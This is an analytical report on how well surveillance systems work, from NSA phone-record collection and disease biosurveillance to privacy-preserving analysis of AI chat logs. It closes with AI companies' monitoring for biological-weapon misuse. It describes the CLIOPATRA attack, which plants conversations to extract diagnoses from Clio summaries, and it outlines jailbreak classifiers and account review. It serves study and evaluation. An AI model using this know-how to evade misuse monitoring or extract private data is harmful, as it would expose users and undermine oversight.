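Secrecy made the program less useful and harder to assess. Agents had to investigate telephone numbers without being told why the NSA found them suspicious, according to the New York Times story reposted in Megalextoria's *Declassified Report Shows Doubts About Value of N.S.A.'s Warrantless Spying*. At the CIA, senior managers had access but too few working analysts did, and those who had it found many of the reports vague. Analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center often could not tell which NSA reports came from the program.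 The inspectors therefore evaluated a program hampered by its own rules, and more open handling might have produced better results.

The program's defenders objected to judging it by its successes. Robert Mueller, the FBI director, told the inspectors that a low success rate did not justify dismissing the program, because the bureau had to follow every lead. Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA, called the program an "early warning system" and valued knowing that someone was watching communications between terrorists abroad and people in the United States. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither includes a level of performance at which the program should stop. The inspectors described several cases in which the program may have helped, but only in the classified version of their report.

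The tips came without reasons, so they did not meet the FBI's existing requirements for opening an investigation. The Justice Department therefore created a lesser kind of inquiry for them, originally called a threat assessment. To open one, an agent needs an authorized purpose and a clear objective, but no particular facts pointing to a crime. The FBI opened and closed about 127,000 assessments between 2018 and 2024, or about 18,000 a year, according to *Oversight Efforts of Opening and Conducting Assessments Should be Strengthened* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. The FBI now uses assessments mostly for matters unrelated to the NSA. Among the types that look into possible crimes or threats, about 14 percent of assessments became investigations, though that does not mean the threats were real.

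### The twelve success stories

After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, the intelligence agencies listed 54 counterterrorism successes to which the phone records or a separate program, section 702, had contributed. Twelve involved the phone records. PCLOB examined all twelve and sorted them by what the records had done, placing some in more than one category.

| What the phone records did | Cases |
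|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no apparent US contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helped rank leads quickly in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Identified a previously unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Led directly to the discovery of a plot | 0 |
| Directly helped to disrupt a plot | 0 |

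Officials most often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered it by reading emails to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, in which someone urgently asked about the right mixture for explosives. The FBI used a national security letter, a demand for records that needs no judge's approval, to identify the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver. Agents followed him to New York, where he learned of the surveillance and abandoned the plan. The phone records supplied a previously unknown number for one of his accomplices, Adis Medunjanin. The FBI already knew about Medunjanin and did not arrest him until January 2010, so neither the speed of the search nor the five years of call history made any visible difference.

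The records did no better in two other well-known cases, an early plan to bomb the New York Stock Exchange and the arrest of David Coleman Headley, who had helped plan the 2008 attack in Mumbai. In both, the NSA sent the FBI telephone numbers that the FBI had already found or later found by other means.

The one unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that his number had an indirect connection to a Somali number used by the terrorist group al-Shabaab. The FBI reopened an earlier investigation of him that it had closed for lack of information, and in 2013 Moalin and three others were found guilty of sending the group money. PCLOB noted that they had not planned an attack, and that agents might have noticed the number anyway because it appeared in other pending investigations. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the convictions but held that the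 collection had been unlawful. It also said that officials' public claims about the role of the phone records did not match the classified record, which makes the program's best example weaker than it seemed in 2014.

Hayden and other officials also argued that the program would have caught two of the September 11 hijackers. One of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, telephoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in early 2000. The NSA listened to the calls without knowing where they came from. The Board replied that the NSA knew the safe house's number and could have asked American companies for records of calls to it, without collecting the whole country's records. The CIA already knew that Mihdhar had a visa for the United States and had failed to tell the FBI.

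The agencies' other main defense was that the phone records could help rule out a domestic link, and PCLOB took this more seriously. In five cases the records suggested that a foreign plot had no connection to the United States, which let investigators concentrate on real threats. The Board still doubted that this benefit justified collecting everyone's records, since it arose only when there was no domestic threat. An empty search was also incomplete reassurance, because a plotter could have used email, as Zazi did with the courier, or a borrowed phone.

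The last argument for the program was that, like fire insurance, it might prove its worth later. Seven years without a discovered plot cannot refute that, because a program that discovers one plot every ten years on average has about an even chance of discovering none in seven. But the Board had other evidence. In nearly every case where the agencies used the records, ordinary methods had produced the same information. The agencies also got no warning from the records of the attempts to bomb the subway, an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 and Times Square in 2010, all of which happened while the program was running.

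The agencies probably have no secret list of better successes, since they chose the twelve cases themselves while their program was under threat. Deterrence is harder to judge. Terrorists who assumed that the NSA was watching may have avoided telephones, which would slow their planning but also leave fewer records to find. No reviewer has measured either effect. The Board voted three to two to recommend ending the program.

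An outside study of public cases reached a similar result. The New America Foundation, a think tank, examined 225 people recruited or inspired by al-Qaeda or its ideology whom US authorities had charged with terrorism after September 11. American phone records had helped to start 1.8 percent of the investigations, according to PBS's *NSA surveillance doesn't stop terrorism, report claims*. Informants, community tips and targeted intelligence operations mattered much more. The study could not count plots that the agencies stopped without bringing charges, but that gap matters less because the Board's members, who had access to classified files, found no such plot.

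### The narrower program that replaced it

Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 with the USA FREEDOM Act. The telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA could obtain only those within two hops of a number that the court had approved. Critics of bulk collection had wanted a method close to this one.

The agency still collected more than 434 million call records, including some duplicates, from just 11 targets in 2018, according to FCW, a publication covering federal technology. That is about 39 million records per target. If a target had 75 contacts who each made or received ten calls a day, a year of their calls would produce about 274,000 records, less than a hundredth of the actual average. Duplicates, targets with several numbers and contacts with very busy lines, such as businesses, probably explain most of the difference. Limiting the number of hops does little to limit the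 data collected once a chain of contacts includes a busy line.

PCLOB reviewed this program in 2020. Two of its members, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, pointed out that the program had cost more than $100 million over three years and that the same kinds of error recurred despite the NSA's considerable efforts to fix them (PCLOB). Companies had sent the NSA records it was not entitled to receive, and in 2018 it deleted everything it had collected since the program began. Two other members, Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze, reported that the program had produced only 15 intelligence reports, and that only two of those gave the FBI information it did not already have (PCLOB). That comes to about $50 million for each report with new information. One of those two reports led the FBI to vet someone and take no further action, and the other led it to open an investigation.

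Bamzai and Nitze blamed the poor results partly on changes in technology since the original program. Communication through internet messaging apps does not create ordinary call records, so the archive became less complete each year. The NSA stopped using the program in early 2019 because it decided that the program's value did not justify the cost and legal problems. The legal authority lapsed in March 2020 when Congress did not renew it. Reviews had found little value in the program before it ended, but the NSA's decision to stop is the strongest evidence of its low value, because the agency had once defended the method as essential.

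### A better verdict on section 702

The other program that Snowden exposed, under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, works differently. The NSA selects particular foreigners whom it reasonably believes to be outside the United States and collects the contents of their emails and calls through American companies. It had about 89,000 such targets in 2013, and it does not need a warrant for each one. When those people communicate with Americans, the agency collects the Americans' side too.

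In July 2014, PCLOB judged section 702 valuable and the core of the program lawful, though it thought the collection and searching of Americans' communications came close to the limit of what was reasonable. In about 30 of the cases it examined, section 702 was the first source to identify unknown terrorists or plots, and in about 20 more it supported an existing investigation. Six months earlier, the board had reviewed the same kind of classified evidence on the phone records program and found that the program had arguably identified one unknown terrorist and no plots.

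Just Security's *New Report Questions Value of Section 702 Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the New America researchers were less impressed. They found that Section 702 had helped to start 4.4 percent of the investigations of the same 225 people. Both results can be right, because New America counted only people charged in the United States, while most of the agencies' 54 successes concerned plots abroad. However, outsiders cannot check the Board's cases, and the Board did not establish in each one whether a narrower method would have worked.

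The contrast suggests that the content of messages between particular suspects made the difference. Zazi's emails revealed his plan and its timing, while his phone records showed only whom he knew. In 2023 the Board again found section 702 valuable, but a majority saw little justification for the FBI's many searches of the collected messages for information about Americans.

### Bio-ALIRT's test in five cities

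When Congress closed Poindexter's office, it let DARPA keep Bio-ALIRT, a disease-surveillance project. Its designers reasoned that people infected in a biological attack would visit doctors and buy medicine days before a laboratory identified the pathogen. A citywide rise in those visits and purchases might therefore give an early warning without identifying any patients.

The basic method of disease surveillance compares today's count with the normal count. If a city's clinics usually record 200 visits for coughs and fevers on a winter weekday, with a standard deviation (the typical variation from day to day) of 15, then a count of 250 is 3.3 standard deviations above normal, and software with a threshold of three would raise an alert. Better algorithms first remove the predictable effects of season and day of the week, then test what remains. Others estimate the probability that the underlying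 rate has changed, or separate slow seasonal changes from sudden ones.

Siegrist and Pavlin's *Bio-ALIRT Biosurveillance Detection Algorithm Evaluation* describes how the project tested such methods in 2003. Five teams received 23 months of real records from Norfolk, Pensacola, Charleston, Seattle and Louisville, with all identifying information removed. The three data sets covered outpatient visits to military clinics, outpatient visits to civilian doctors, and prescriptions paid for by the military health system. On average, the civilian data covered a quarter of each area's population. About 250 diagnostic codes marked a visit as respiratory or gastrointestinal.

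A separate group of doctors and epidemiologists studied the records and decided when outbreaks had begun and peaked, and when health officials would probably have noticed them. The teams trained their software on the first 14 months, with two outbreaks marked, and then had to find the outbreaks in the last nine months as if the data were arriving day by day. An algorithm had to raise an alert between the start of an outbreak and the date officials would have recognized it. For each city and type of illness, the evaluators set each algorithm's threshold so that it produced one false alert every two, four or six weeks.

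The best algorithms caught all the outbreaks, often on the day they began, even when limited to one false alert every two weeks. On average, they detected outbreaks more than 18 days before officials would have noticed. Their lead was longer for seasonal respiratory illness than for gastrointestinal outbreaks, in which cases rose faster.

Detecting an outbreak at some point in an 18-day window is limited evidence that an algorithm works, because an alarm that went off at random once every two weeks would have about a 74 percent chance of doing the same. At one false alarm every six weeks, the chance would be 35 percent. The best algorithms often fired on the first day, which is stronger evidence because random alarms at the two-week rate would do so only about 7 percent of the time.

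The 18-day lead is also less certain than it appears, because it was measured against the experts' estimate of when officials would have noticed the outbreaks, not a record of when any official did. Nobody asked the five cities whether the outbreaks had occurred. The experts identified them in the same data that the algorithms searched, with help from a simple detection algorithm, so the test partly measured whether one kind of software agreed with another. Siegrist and Pavlin acknowledge that the sample of 15 outbreaks was too small to tell whether one algorithm was significantly better than another.

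Most importantly, the test used influenza and stomach illness as stand-ins for an attack. Siegrist and Pavlin considered these reasonable substitutes, but they expected cases from a released pathogen to follow a different curve. An epidemic that builds over weeks gives software plenty of time to detect it before people do. Anthrax released in a single cloud would make many people sick within days, and doctors might notice almost as soon as the software did. In a separate simulation, researchers added cases from an imagined attack to ordinary health data, and the system first detected the attack between the third and sixth day. How quickly and how often the system detected an attack depended on how many people were infected.

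A false alarm rate that looks modest for one city would produce many alerts nationally. Monitoring two types of illness in 100 cities would create 200 data series. One false alert every two weeks in each series would mean 100 a week nationally, and one every six weeks would mean about 33. Health departments would have to investigate every alert to find the rare one that mattered.

### BioSense, BioWatch and the Integration Center

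In 2003, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started BioSense, a national system for analyzing health records automatically. Howard Burkom of Johns Hopkins and Julie Pavlin of Walter Reed, who had both taken part in DARPA's Bio-ALIRT project, were among the researchers who tried to improve BioSense's algorithms. Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009), in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, added artificial cases to real data from 308 military facilities and 340 hospital emergency departments and measured how often the software detected them.

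Their changes addressed two causes of false alarms. A small clinic that rarely sees a certain symptom has daily counts with a standard deviation near zero, so two patients on one day can look like an emergency. Requiring a standard deviation of at least one solved this. Adjusting for the total number of visits kept a generally busy day from looking like an outbreak. The changes made the software more sensitive at a fixed alert rate of 1 percent, but across 648 facilities that rate still produces six or seven alerts a day for each type of illness, nearly all of them false.

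Health departments largely ignored the alerts. Uscher-Pines and colleagues surveyed departments in several states and found that fewer than half had a written protocol for responding to an alert. The departments investigated fewer than 15 percent of alerts in depth. Many recalled that the systems were originally meant for early warning, but none reported using its system for that. The classified prediction market similarly produced respectable forecasts that no official was waiting to use.

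The system survived because it was useful for other things. Officials use its successor, the CDC's National Syndromic Surveillance Program, to follow influenza, heat illness and drug overdoses. The program receives data from roughly four-fifths of the country's emergency departments. Its main analysis software, ESSENCE, began as the Walter Reed system that supplied Bio-ALIRT's military data.

The Department of Homeland Security took a more direct approach with BioWatch, which also began in 2003. Pumps in more than 30 metropolitan areas draw air through filters, which technicians collect by hand and take to a laboratory to test for the DNA of a short list of pathogens. A result may come 12 to 36 hours after a release. That would be days before clinic data showed an outbreak, and could allow officials to hand out antibiotics before people became ill. BioWatch can detect a release only if the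 pathogen is on the list and the contaminated air passes a pump.

Congress's auditors concluded in 2015 that the department lacked reliable information about whether BioWatch could detect an attack. The department had tested parts of the system but had never defined the size of attack it was supposed to detect, so nobody could judge whether the tests showed success. In 2014, the department had canceled an automated replacement after estimates put its lifetime cost at $5.8 billion. BioWatch's alarms came from bacteria living naturally in the environment, some of them harmless relatives of the target species. The laboratories had correctly detected DNA that was present, but officials could not tell from an alarm alone whether anyone had attacked the city.

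The department then tried sensors that would monitor the air continuously and flag unusual changes. In 2021 the auditors reported that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust could produce signals like those of a pathogen. TIA's successors had failed at the same problem of defining what is normal, in their case for people's behavior. BioWatch kept using its manual filters. The administration's budget request for fiscal 2026 proposed dissolving the office that ran BioWatch and moving the work elsewhere in the department.

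In 2007 Congress gave the National Biosurveillance Integration Center a mandate to combine information from health, agriculture, environmental and intelligence agencies, an aim close to TIA's. The center was supposed to overcome the limits of any single source. Government auditors found in 2015 that other agencies shared little of their data with it, sometimes for legal reasons and sometimes because they saw no benefit. Many of its partners told the auditors that its reports contained little they didn't already know. One option the auditors gave Congress was to repeal the center's mandate. Even with good software, an office that can only request data from agencies with their own analysts has little to offer them in return.

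### Wastewater and sequencing

The COVID-19 pandemic made sewage a source of data for disease surveillance. Infected people shed viruses into it, often before they feel ill and whether or not they seek care, and one sample from a treatment plant covers everyone whose sewage flows there. The CDC set up the National Wastewater Surveillance System in September 2020, and by 2025 it was collecting samples from well over a thousand sites serving more than 100 million people. That year the administration proposed cutting the system's annual budget from about $125 million to about $25 million.

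Most of this testing looks only for chosen pathogens, so it can miss others. In July 2022, doctors diagnosed polio in a young man from Rockland County, New York, who had become paralyzed. Local programs had already been collecting sewage to track COVID-19, but nobody had tested it for poliovirus. When laboratories did so after the diagnosis, they found the virus in samples from as early as April.

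Metagenomic sequencing is meant to close that gap by reading a sample's genetic material without choosing a target in advance. Software can then look for sequences from known dangerous pathogens, signs of genetic engineering, or any unfamiliar sequence that grows exponentially from week to week. The last method could in principle detect a pathogen no one has seen before.

New viruses are hard to detect in sewage because human viruses make up a tiny share of its genetic material. Suppose that when 1 percent of a city becomes infected in a week, one sequence in 100 million comes from the new virus. A laboratory that reads a billion sequences a week would then find about ten from the virus. In a city of a million people, 10,000 would have been infected that week. Ten times as much sequencing would find the same number when only 1,000 people were newly infected, which is a little over three weeks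 earlier if infections double every week.

These methods therefore suit a contagious disease that spreads quietly for weeks, the kind of attack that would take longest to show up in clinic data. They would do much less against anthrax, which does not normally spread from person to person. Sequencing programs such as the Nucleic Acid Observatory, run by the nonprofit SecureBio, were still pilots in 2025. Natural outbreaks can show how sensitive such a system is, but its ability to recognize an engineered pathogen is untested.

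### Grouped data and named people

Disease surveillance can work with counts because an outbreak is a property of a population. Bio-ALIRT's teams needed dates, diagnoses, ages and postal codes, but no names. The NSA's search could not be anonymous because its only product was a list of particular people's telephone numbers. A false outbreak alert takes up some hours of an epidemiologist's time, while a false lead about a person can lead to a visit from an FBI agent. Health officials need patients' records to investigate a serious alert, but they can wait until a group of cases justifies looking at them.

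Disease surveillance based on counts misses small attacks. The anthrax letters of 2001 made 22 people ill in several states and killed five. These cases would not have noticeably raised any city's total of respiratory complaints. A Florida doctor recognized the first case from a patient's spinal fluid.

Disease surveillance also cannot prevent an attack, because every system described here detects something that an attacker has already released. Finding the plotters beforehand would save all the victims, while an outbreak alert can save only those whom treatment or isolation can still protect, and their number depends on the disease. Antibiotics given before symptoms appear prevent most deaths from inhaled anthrax, so a warning two days earlier could save many lives. For a fast-spreading virus with no treatment, the benefit would depend on whether officials were willing to order closures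 based on an early and uncertain signal.

Ordinary illness tests disease surveillance repeatedly, which is a great practical advantage. Bio-ALIRT's evaluators could use 15 outbreaks in five cities, whereas PCLOB found no plot that the phone records had uncovered in seven years. Engineers can improve a system whose failures show up every winter, and its users have a reason to keep it running when there is no attack.

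Neither kind of evaluation has measured deterrence. An attacker who knows about BioWatch might give up, or might choose a city without its air samplers or a pathogen that the laboratories do not test for. The phone program was secret for most of the time it ran, so during those years it could deter only people who suspected it existed.

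## Prototypes for searching records without exposing people

Some of TIA's researchers were designing tools that would first show an analyst anonymous results, as in disease surveillance, and identify a person only after the analyst had shown a reason to know. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, DARPA called this work Genisys Privacy Protection and planned to spend $13.8 million on it from fiscal 2003 to 2005. The $3.9 million planned for 2003 was about 3 percent of the Information Awareness Office's request for that year. DARPA expected software that protected Americans' identities in 2004 and automatic auditing of analysts in 2006, both well after the first search tools but before the full prototype.

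### The privacy appliance

Part of the money went to the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a Xerox subsidiary in California. Nextgov's *DARPA funds TIA privacy study* (2003) reported that PARC had won a 42-month contract worth more than $3.5 million that April. A team under Teresa Lunt set out to design a "privacy appliance", a device that would sit between the analyst and a database and control which results the analyst received.

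In *Privacy Appliance Is OK*, PARC's president, Mark Bernstein (2003), wrote that each company would own and run the appliance in front of its own records and would decide what access, if any, to give the government. A trusted independent organization would run another appliance for questions that spanned several companies' data.

The project's report, *Protecting the Privacy of Individuals in Terrorist Tracking Applications* (Golle, Thornton and colleagues, 2005), describes a design with three parts. Access control would release identifying details only to people with the authority to see them. An audit log would immediately record every use of the data in a form that nobody could later alter. Inference control would block questions whose answers could identify an ordinary citizen.

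Inference control is the hardest of these, because harmless answers can be combined to reveal something private. Suppose the appliance refuses any question that matches fewer than ten people. An analyst asks how many residents of a town rented a truck in May, and learns that 41 did. The analyst then asks the same question but excludes men born in 1968, and learns that 40 did. If the town has only one man born in 1968, the analyst now knows that he rented a truck. To prevent this, the appliance would have to check each question against all the earlier ones, including those of colleagues who might pool their answers. *Inference Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes early defenses of this kind as "not very successful", because people kept finding new ways around them.

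Critics objected to the device's purpose as well as its prospects. The columnist Cameron Sturdevant argued in eWeek's *Privacy Appliance is Anything But* (2003) that it would make "fishing expeditions" easier and that companies should oppose it. Bernstein replied that the appliance would add to whatever controls a company already had. That answers the worry about exposed names, but not Sturdevant's point that a reassuring device might persuade companies to open records they would otherwise have kept closed.

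### One query, from a count to a name

In 2002, a DARPA advisory panel proposed selective revelation, in which analysts would see only a sanitized description of a result until they obtained permission for more. In *Privacy-Preserving Surveillance Using Databases from Daily Life*, Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, turned this idea into a scale that runs from anonymous data in normal times to named records once investigators have found a problem. She modeled the scale on the way a police officer must persuade a judge before searching a house.

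Suppose an analyst fears a truck bomb and wants to know who bought ammonium nitrate and rented a truck in the same month. If PARC's appliance applied such a scale, the search might go like this:

1. The independent appliance sends the question to the appliances at the fertilizer dealers and truck companies, and matches their customers out of the analyst's sight. The analyst learns that 60 people in the region fit, most of whom buy fertilizer every spring.
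2. The analyst asks about first-time buyers who paid cash. Only four people fit, so the appliance declines to answer.
3. The analyst shows a supervisor that the pattern is unusual enough, under rules set in advance, to justify more detail. The appliance then releases the four records without names. "Person 17" bought two tons on 3 May, rented a truck on 9 May and gave the two firms different addresses.
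4. The analyst takes this record to a judge. With a court order, the appliance releases the name of person 17 and nothing more about the other three.

The log would hold each question, answer and authorization. Even so, information leaks before the judge sees anything. The analyst learns from the refusal in the second step that the group is small, and a neighbor might recognize person 17 from the dates alone. Sweeney likewise distinguishes "de-identified" records, which lack names, from records that are provably anonymous.

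PARC wanted to require the equivalent of a search warrant before anyone saw a name, but Sweeney's version could work without a judge's approval. She had built a system for detecting bioterrorism in which hospitals, doctors and laboratories sent anonymized reports to a health agency. When an algorithm found an unusual number of respiratory cases, the system automatically released more detail, then full identities if the evidence of an outbreak grew.

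Releasing more detailed records automatically suits tracking outbreaks better than searching for plotters. In the earlier example of a search for plotters, an automatic rule would have opened more detailed records on about 3 million innocent people, while a judge would have needed further evidence to name anybody. Selective revelation reduces the harm from each false alarm but not the number of false alarms.

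### The Council's technical objections

The National Research Council's 2008 report found that the plans lacked detail where they most needed it. Both Sweeney and the PARC team relied on k-anonymity. A set of records is k-anonymous if each person's identifying details match those of at least k − 1 other people in it. If k is 5, a data owner might replace birth dates with decades and addresses with counties until everyone shared a description with at least four others. The Council also described a related practice of reporting only a total or an average for each group of k people.

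The Council complained that neither proposal explained how this would work in a search for terrorists, or what an analyst could do with the results. In the fertilizer example, if person 17 bought two tons and the other four people in the group bought none, the analyst would see an average of 0.4 tons and no suspicious buyer.

Another objection was that protecting each database separately does not protect the merged one. Suppose a pharmacy's released records leave Maria indistinguishable from four other customers, and an airline's leave her indistinguishable from four other passengers. If she is the only person in both groups, anyone who combines the releases can identify her. The Council acknowledged that PARC had recognized this problem, since its diagrams included another appliance for the combined data. But that appliance would have had to link the companies' records on named people, which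 made it the most sensitive part of the system.

The Council's last objection was that no method of this kind helps once an authorized user asks for the exact, linked records. PARC's only protection then was the log. The Department of Defense hoped it would stop analysts from misusing data "without being identified as the culprits", and the risk of being identified might well deter an analyst from looking up a former spouse. But the log would do little about misuse that an agency's leaders had approved. For example, the NSA began collecting Americans' phone records on the president's authority, so a perfect log would have recorded the searches as authorized.

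### What the cancellation ended

The Council called the privacy appliance "an attendant casualty" of the vote against TIA, and found it ironic that data mining continued while research on managing privacy did not. Peter Harsha, who represented the Computing Research Association in Washington, made a similar complaint in *Total Information Awareness* (Harsha 2006). He had noted in April 2004 that PARC's privacy work had lost its funding, and was frustrated that many of the people then calling for more privacy research had called loudest for TIA's cancellation. His association had opposed both deploying TIA and banning the research. Jim Harper, the critic of predictive data mining, took the opposing side at the same conference, arguing that campaigners try to kill government programs while they are small because large ones are too hard to kill.

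The Council and Harsha were right about the money. The contract was meant to run for three and a half years but lost its funding within one. Work on the ideas continued. The PARC team published its design in 2005, and *Web-Based Inference Detection*, by Staddon, Golle and Zimny, describes tools that two of the team's members later built to warn data owners what outsiders could deduce from a planned release. Jonas and Swire (2006) developed the case for unalterable audit logs in a report for the Markle Foundation. DARPA itself returned to the subject in 2015 with Brandeis, a program that funded ways to compute on private data without revealing it.

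The more specific loss was the chance to test PARC's device and perhaps learn whether analysts could do useful work from sanitized answers, a question the Council found unanswered. The search tools moved to a classified network with real users, but nobody has published a comparable trial of the device.

### Clio

AI companies now hold records at least as revealing as those TIA hoped to search. Anthropic uses a system called Clio to study people's conversations with its AI model, Claude (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). One Claude model summarizes each conversation under instructions to leave out private details. Software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. Another model, also told to leave out private details, writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain them. An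 analyst sees the title and size of a group, such as people debugging web applications, but none of the conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the accuracy of this process on 19,476 invented conversations. Clio assigned 94 percent of them to the correct topic out of 20. On a separate set about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84 percent. To test privacy, they had a Claude model grade 5,000 real conversations. About 10 percent contained information that could identify a person or a small group. That share fell to 1.5 percent in the first summaries and zero in the final descriptions.

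Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, a help page, states that Clio's insights into usage patterns never concern a specific individual. But when the company looks for misuse, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results to accounts. In one case Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. This practice is close to selective revelation, except that company policy, rather than a warrant, governs when staff can identify accounts.

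Clio is poorly suited to finding a lone attacker. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it finds only patterns that recur across many conversations and is "not useful" for a single case of extreme misuse. It can also exaggerate problems. In its guidance for outside researchers, Anthropic warns that if they ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing is wrong, and that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst".

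### Tests of how much Clio leaks

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) reported that groups at Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit METR had each used Clio, now renamed Anthropic Insights, on about 250,000 conversations. Before publishing the results, the company gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in computing credits to try to identify anyone. They identified no one, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

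Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran a harsher test in *CLIOPATRA*, using their own copy of Clio filled with public chats and invented medical conversations. Their attacker could plant conversations in the data and knew the target's age, sex and one symptom. When the system ran on the weakest of four families of AI models, the attacker recovered the diagnosis in 65 percent of cases and almost never gave a wrong one. With Claude models, the attacker recovered it in 17 percent of cases.

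Larger collections were safer. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of exposed diagnoses fell as the number of chats grew:

| Chats analyzed | Diagnoses the attacker recovered |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2% |

The automated privacy check flagged none of the 163 descriptions that had revealed a diagnosis, and gave more than half of them the best possible score. It treated age, sex and symptoms as harmless because none of them is a name, but an attacker can combine them, as PARC's analyst could combine two counts.

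Anthropic considers planting conversations impractical, because an outsider would not know when a study was sampling and most planted chats would never enter the sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people who know them, might have that information, and that the Imperial College audit did not test for it. For the attack to work, the target's conversation must also enter the sample. If a study drew one conversation in a thousand, a 2 percent success rate would mean one chance in 50,000 of exposing a given conversation. That risk is small for any one user, but it depends on the sampling, because the privacy check failed completely.

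The main alternative is a mathematical guarantee. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a Google Research project, rebuilt a system like Clio around differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published result. Adding or removing a conversation can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance for failure, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. When ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7.

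Annamalai and colleagues tested Urania with ε at 25, where the factor is about 72 billion and the formal guarantee means almost nothing. Even so, the attacker's confident guesses were right only 15 to 51 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent against Clio. To provide this protection, Urania describes each group using only a list of approved keywords, and it misses some topics. Its guarantee covers single conversations, so someone who discusses the same illness in twenty chats gets less protection. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (November 2026) has since used the method to analyze prompts for AI image generation.

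A differentially private analysis cannot identify a lone plotter, because its results are almost the same whether or not that person's conversation is in the data. A company that wants both privacy and detection needs a separate, controlled way to trace a suspicious conversation to an account.

### Structured transparency

In 2020 Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues proposed a general framework for such arrangements, called structured transparency. It aims to let someone learn the answer to an agreed question and nothing else, much as a sniffer dog can reveal explosives in a suitcase without anyone seeing the other contents. The framework has five requirements. The people running the analysis should not see the raw data, and the result should not reveal it. Others should be able to verify that the data is genuine and that the analysis was done correctly. No single party should be able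 to change the rules alone.

These requirements are useful for comparing designs, though they are not software and so have no leak rate to measure. PARC's plan covered the first two on paper and partly met the last by giving the appliance for combined data to an independent organization. Clio meets the first two imperfectly, and the Imperial College audit was an outside check on the second. Clio does not meet the last, because Anthropic holds the conversations, runs the software, sets the thresholds and decides when its staff may trace a result to an account.

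## Reports from AI companies on monitoring for biological misuse

When Anthropic or OpenAI suspects that a user wants help with a biological weapon, its staff can review that person's conversations and close the account. Software finds most of these users by checking conversations as they happen. This is pattern-based search, the part of TIA that never got beyond simulations, though the companies search only their own records. Both companies greatly strengthened the monitoring in mid-2025, when they could no longer rule out that their newest models would help an amateur make a biological weapon.

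### Why the companies acted in 2025

Anthropic ties its protections to what a model can do, and one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, the set of protections meant for models that cross this threshold. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed it, but described the decision as precautionary because the model's test results had improved too much to rule that out.

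Those tests measured knowledge and planning. In one, which Anthropic described in the Opus 4 system card, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25 percent, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63 percent. The groups were small, and someone with a good plan would still have much to do before they had a weapon.

OpenAI described its safeguards in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on 18 June 2025. Its "High" threshold is similar to Anthropic's and applies to models that give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. BGR reported that OpenAI placed o3, then one of its strongest models, below that threshold. Yet that spring o3 had scored 43.8 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical laboratory questions, while expert virologists scored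 22.1 percent. Evidently OpenAI did not think that a model's ability to answer hard questions meant it could make a novice competent. OpenAI first applied the High safeguards to its ChatGPT agent in July, then to GPT-5 in August. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, employees kept finding dangerous answers after GPT-5's release, but OpenAI lowered the model's risk rating that fall.

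The best experiment on amateurs suggests that mid-2025 AI models helped them modestly at most. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either AI models or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the steps for rebuilding a virus. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core sequence, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Because so few people completed the sequence, the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit.

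The trial is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Anthropic now worries about trained scientists as well as amateurs. It wrote in its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), that its 2025 models fell well short of meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could not give the same assurance about current ones. It therefore released Claude Fable 5 with filters that block a much wider range of biology.

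### From a flagged message to a closed account

The companies first train the model to refuse dangerous requests. A classifier, a separate program trained to recognize certain content, then checks the exchange. Anthropic runs some classifiers in real time to block answers, and more powerful ones afterwards to look for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. It trains the real-time classifiers on examples that an AI model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. *Risky Business*, an article from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), reports that OpenAI uses one automated step to pick out conversations about biology and another to judge whether the answers are dangerous.

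Human reviewers can then consider evidence that a classifier lacks when it judges a single exchange, such as the account's other conversations, its apparent location and the institution where the user works. If they conclude that the user broke the rules, they can suspend or ban the account. OpenAI's published measures also include contacting law enforcement when appropriate, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*. BGR quoted the company as reserving this for "egregious cases".

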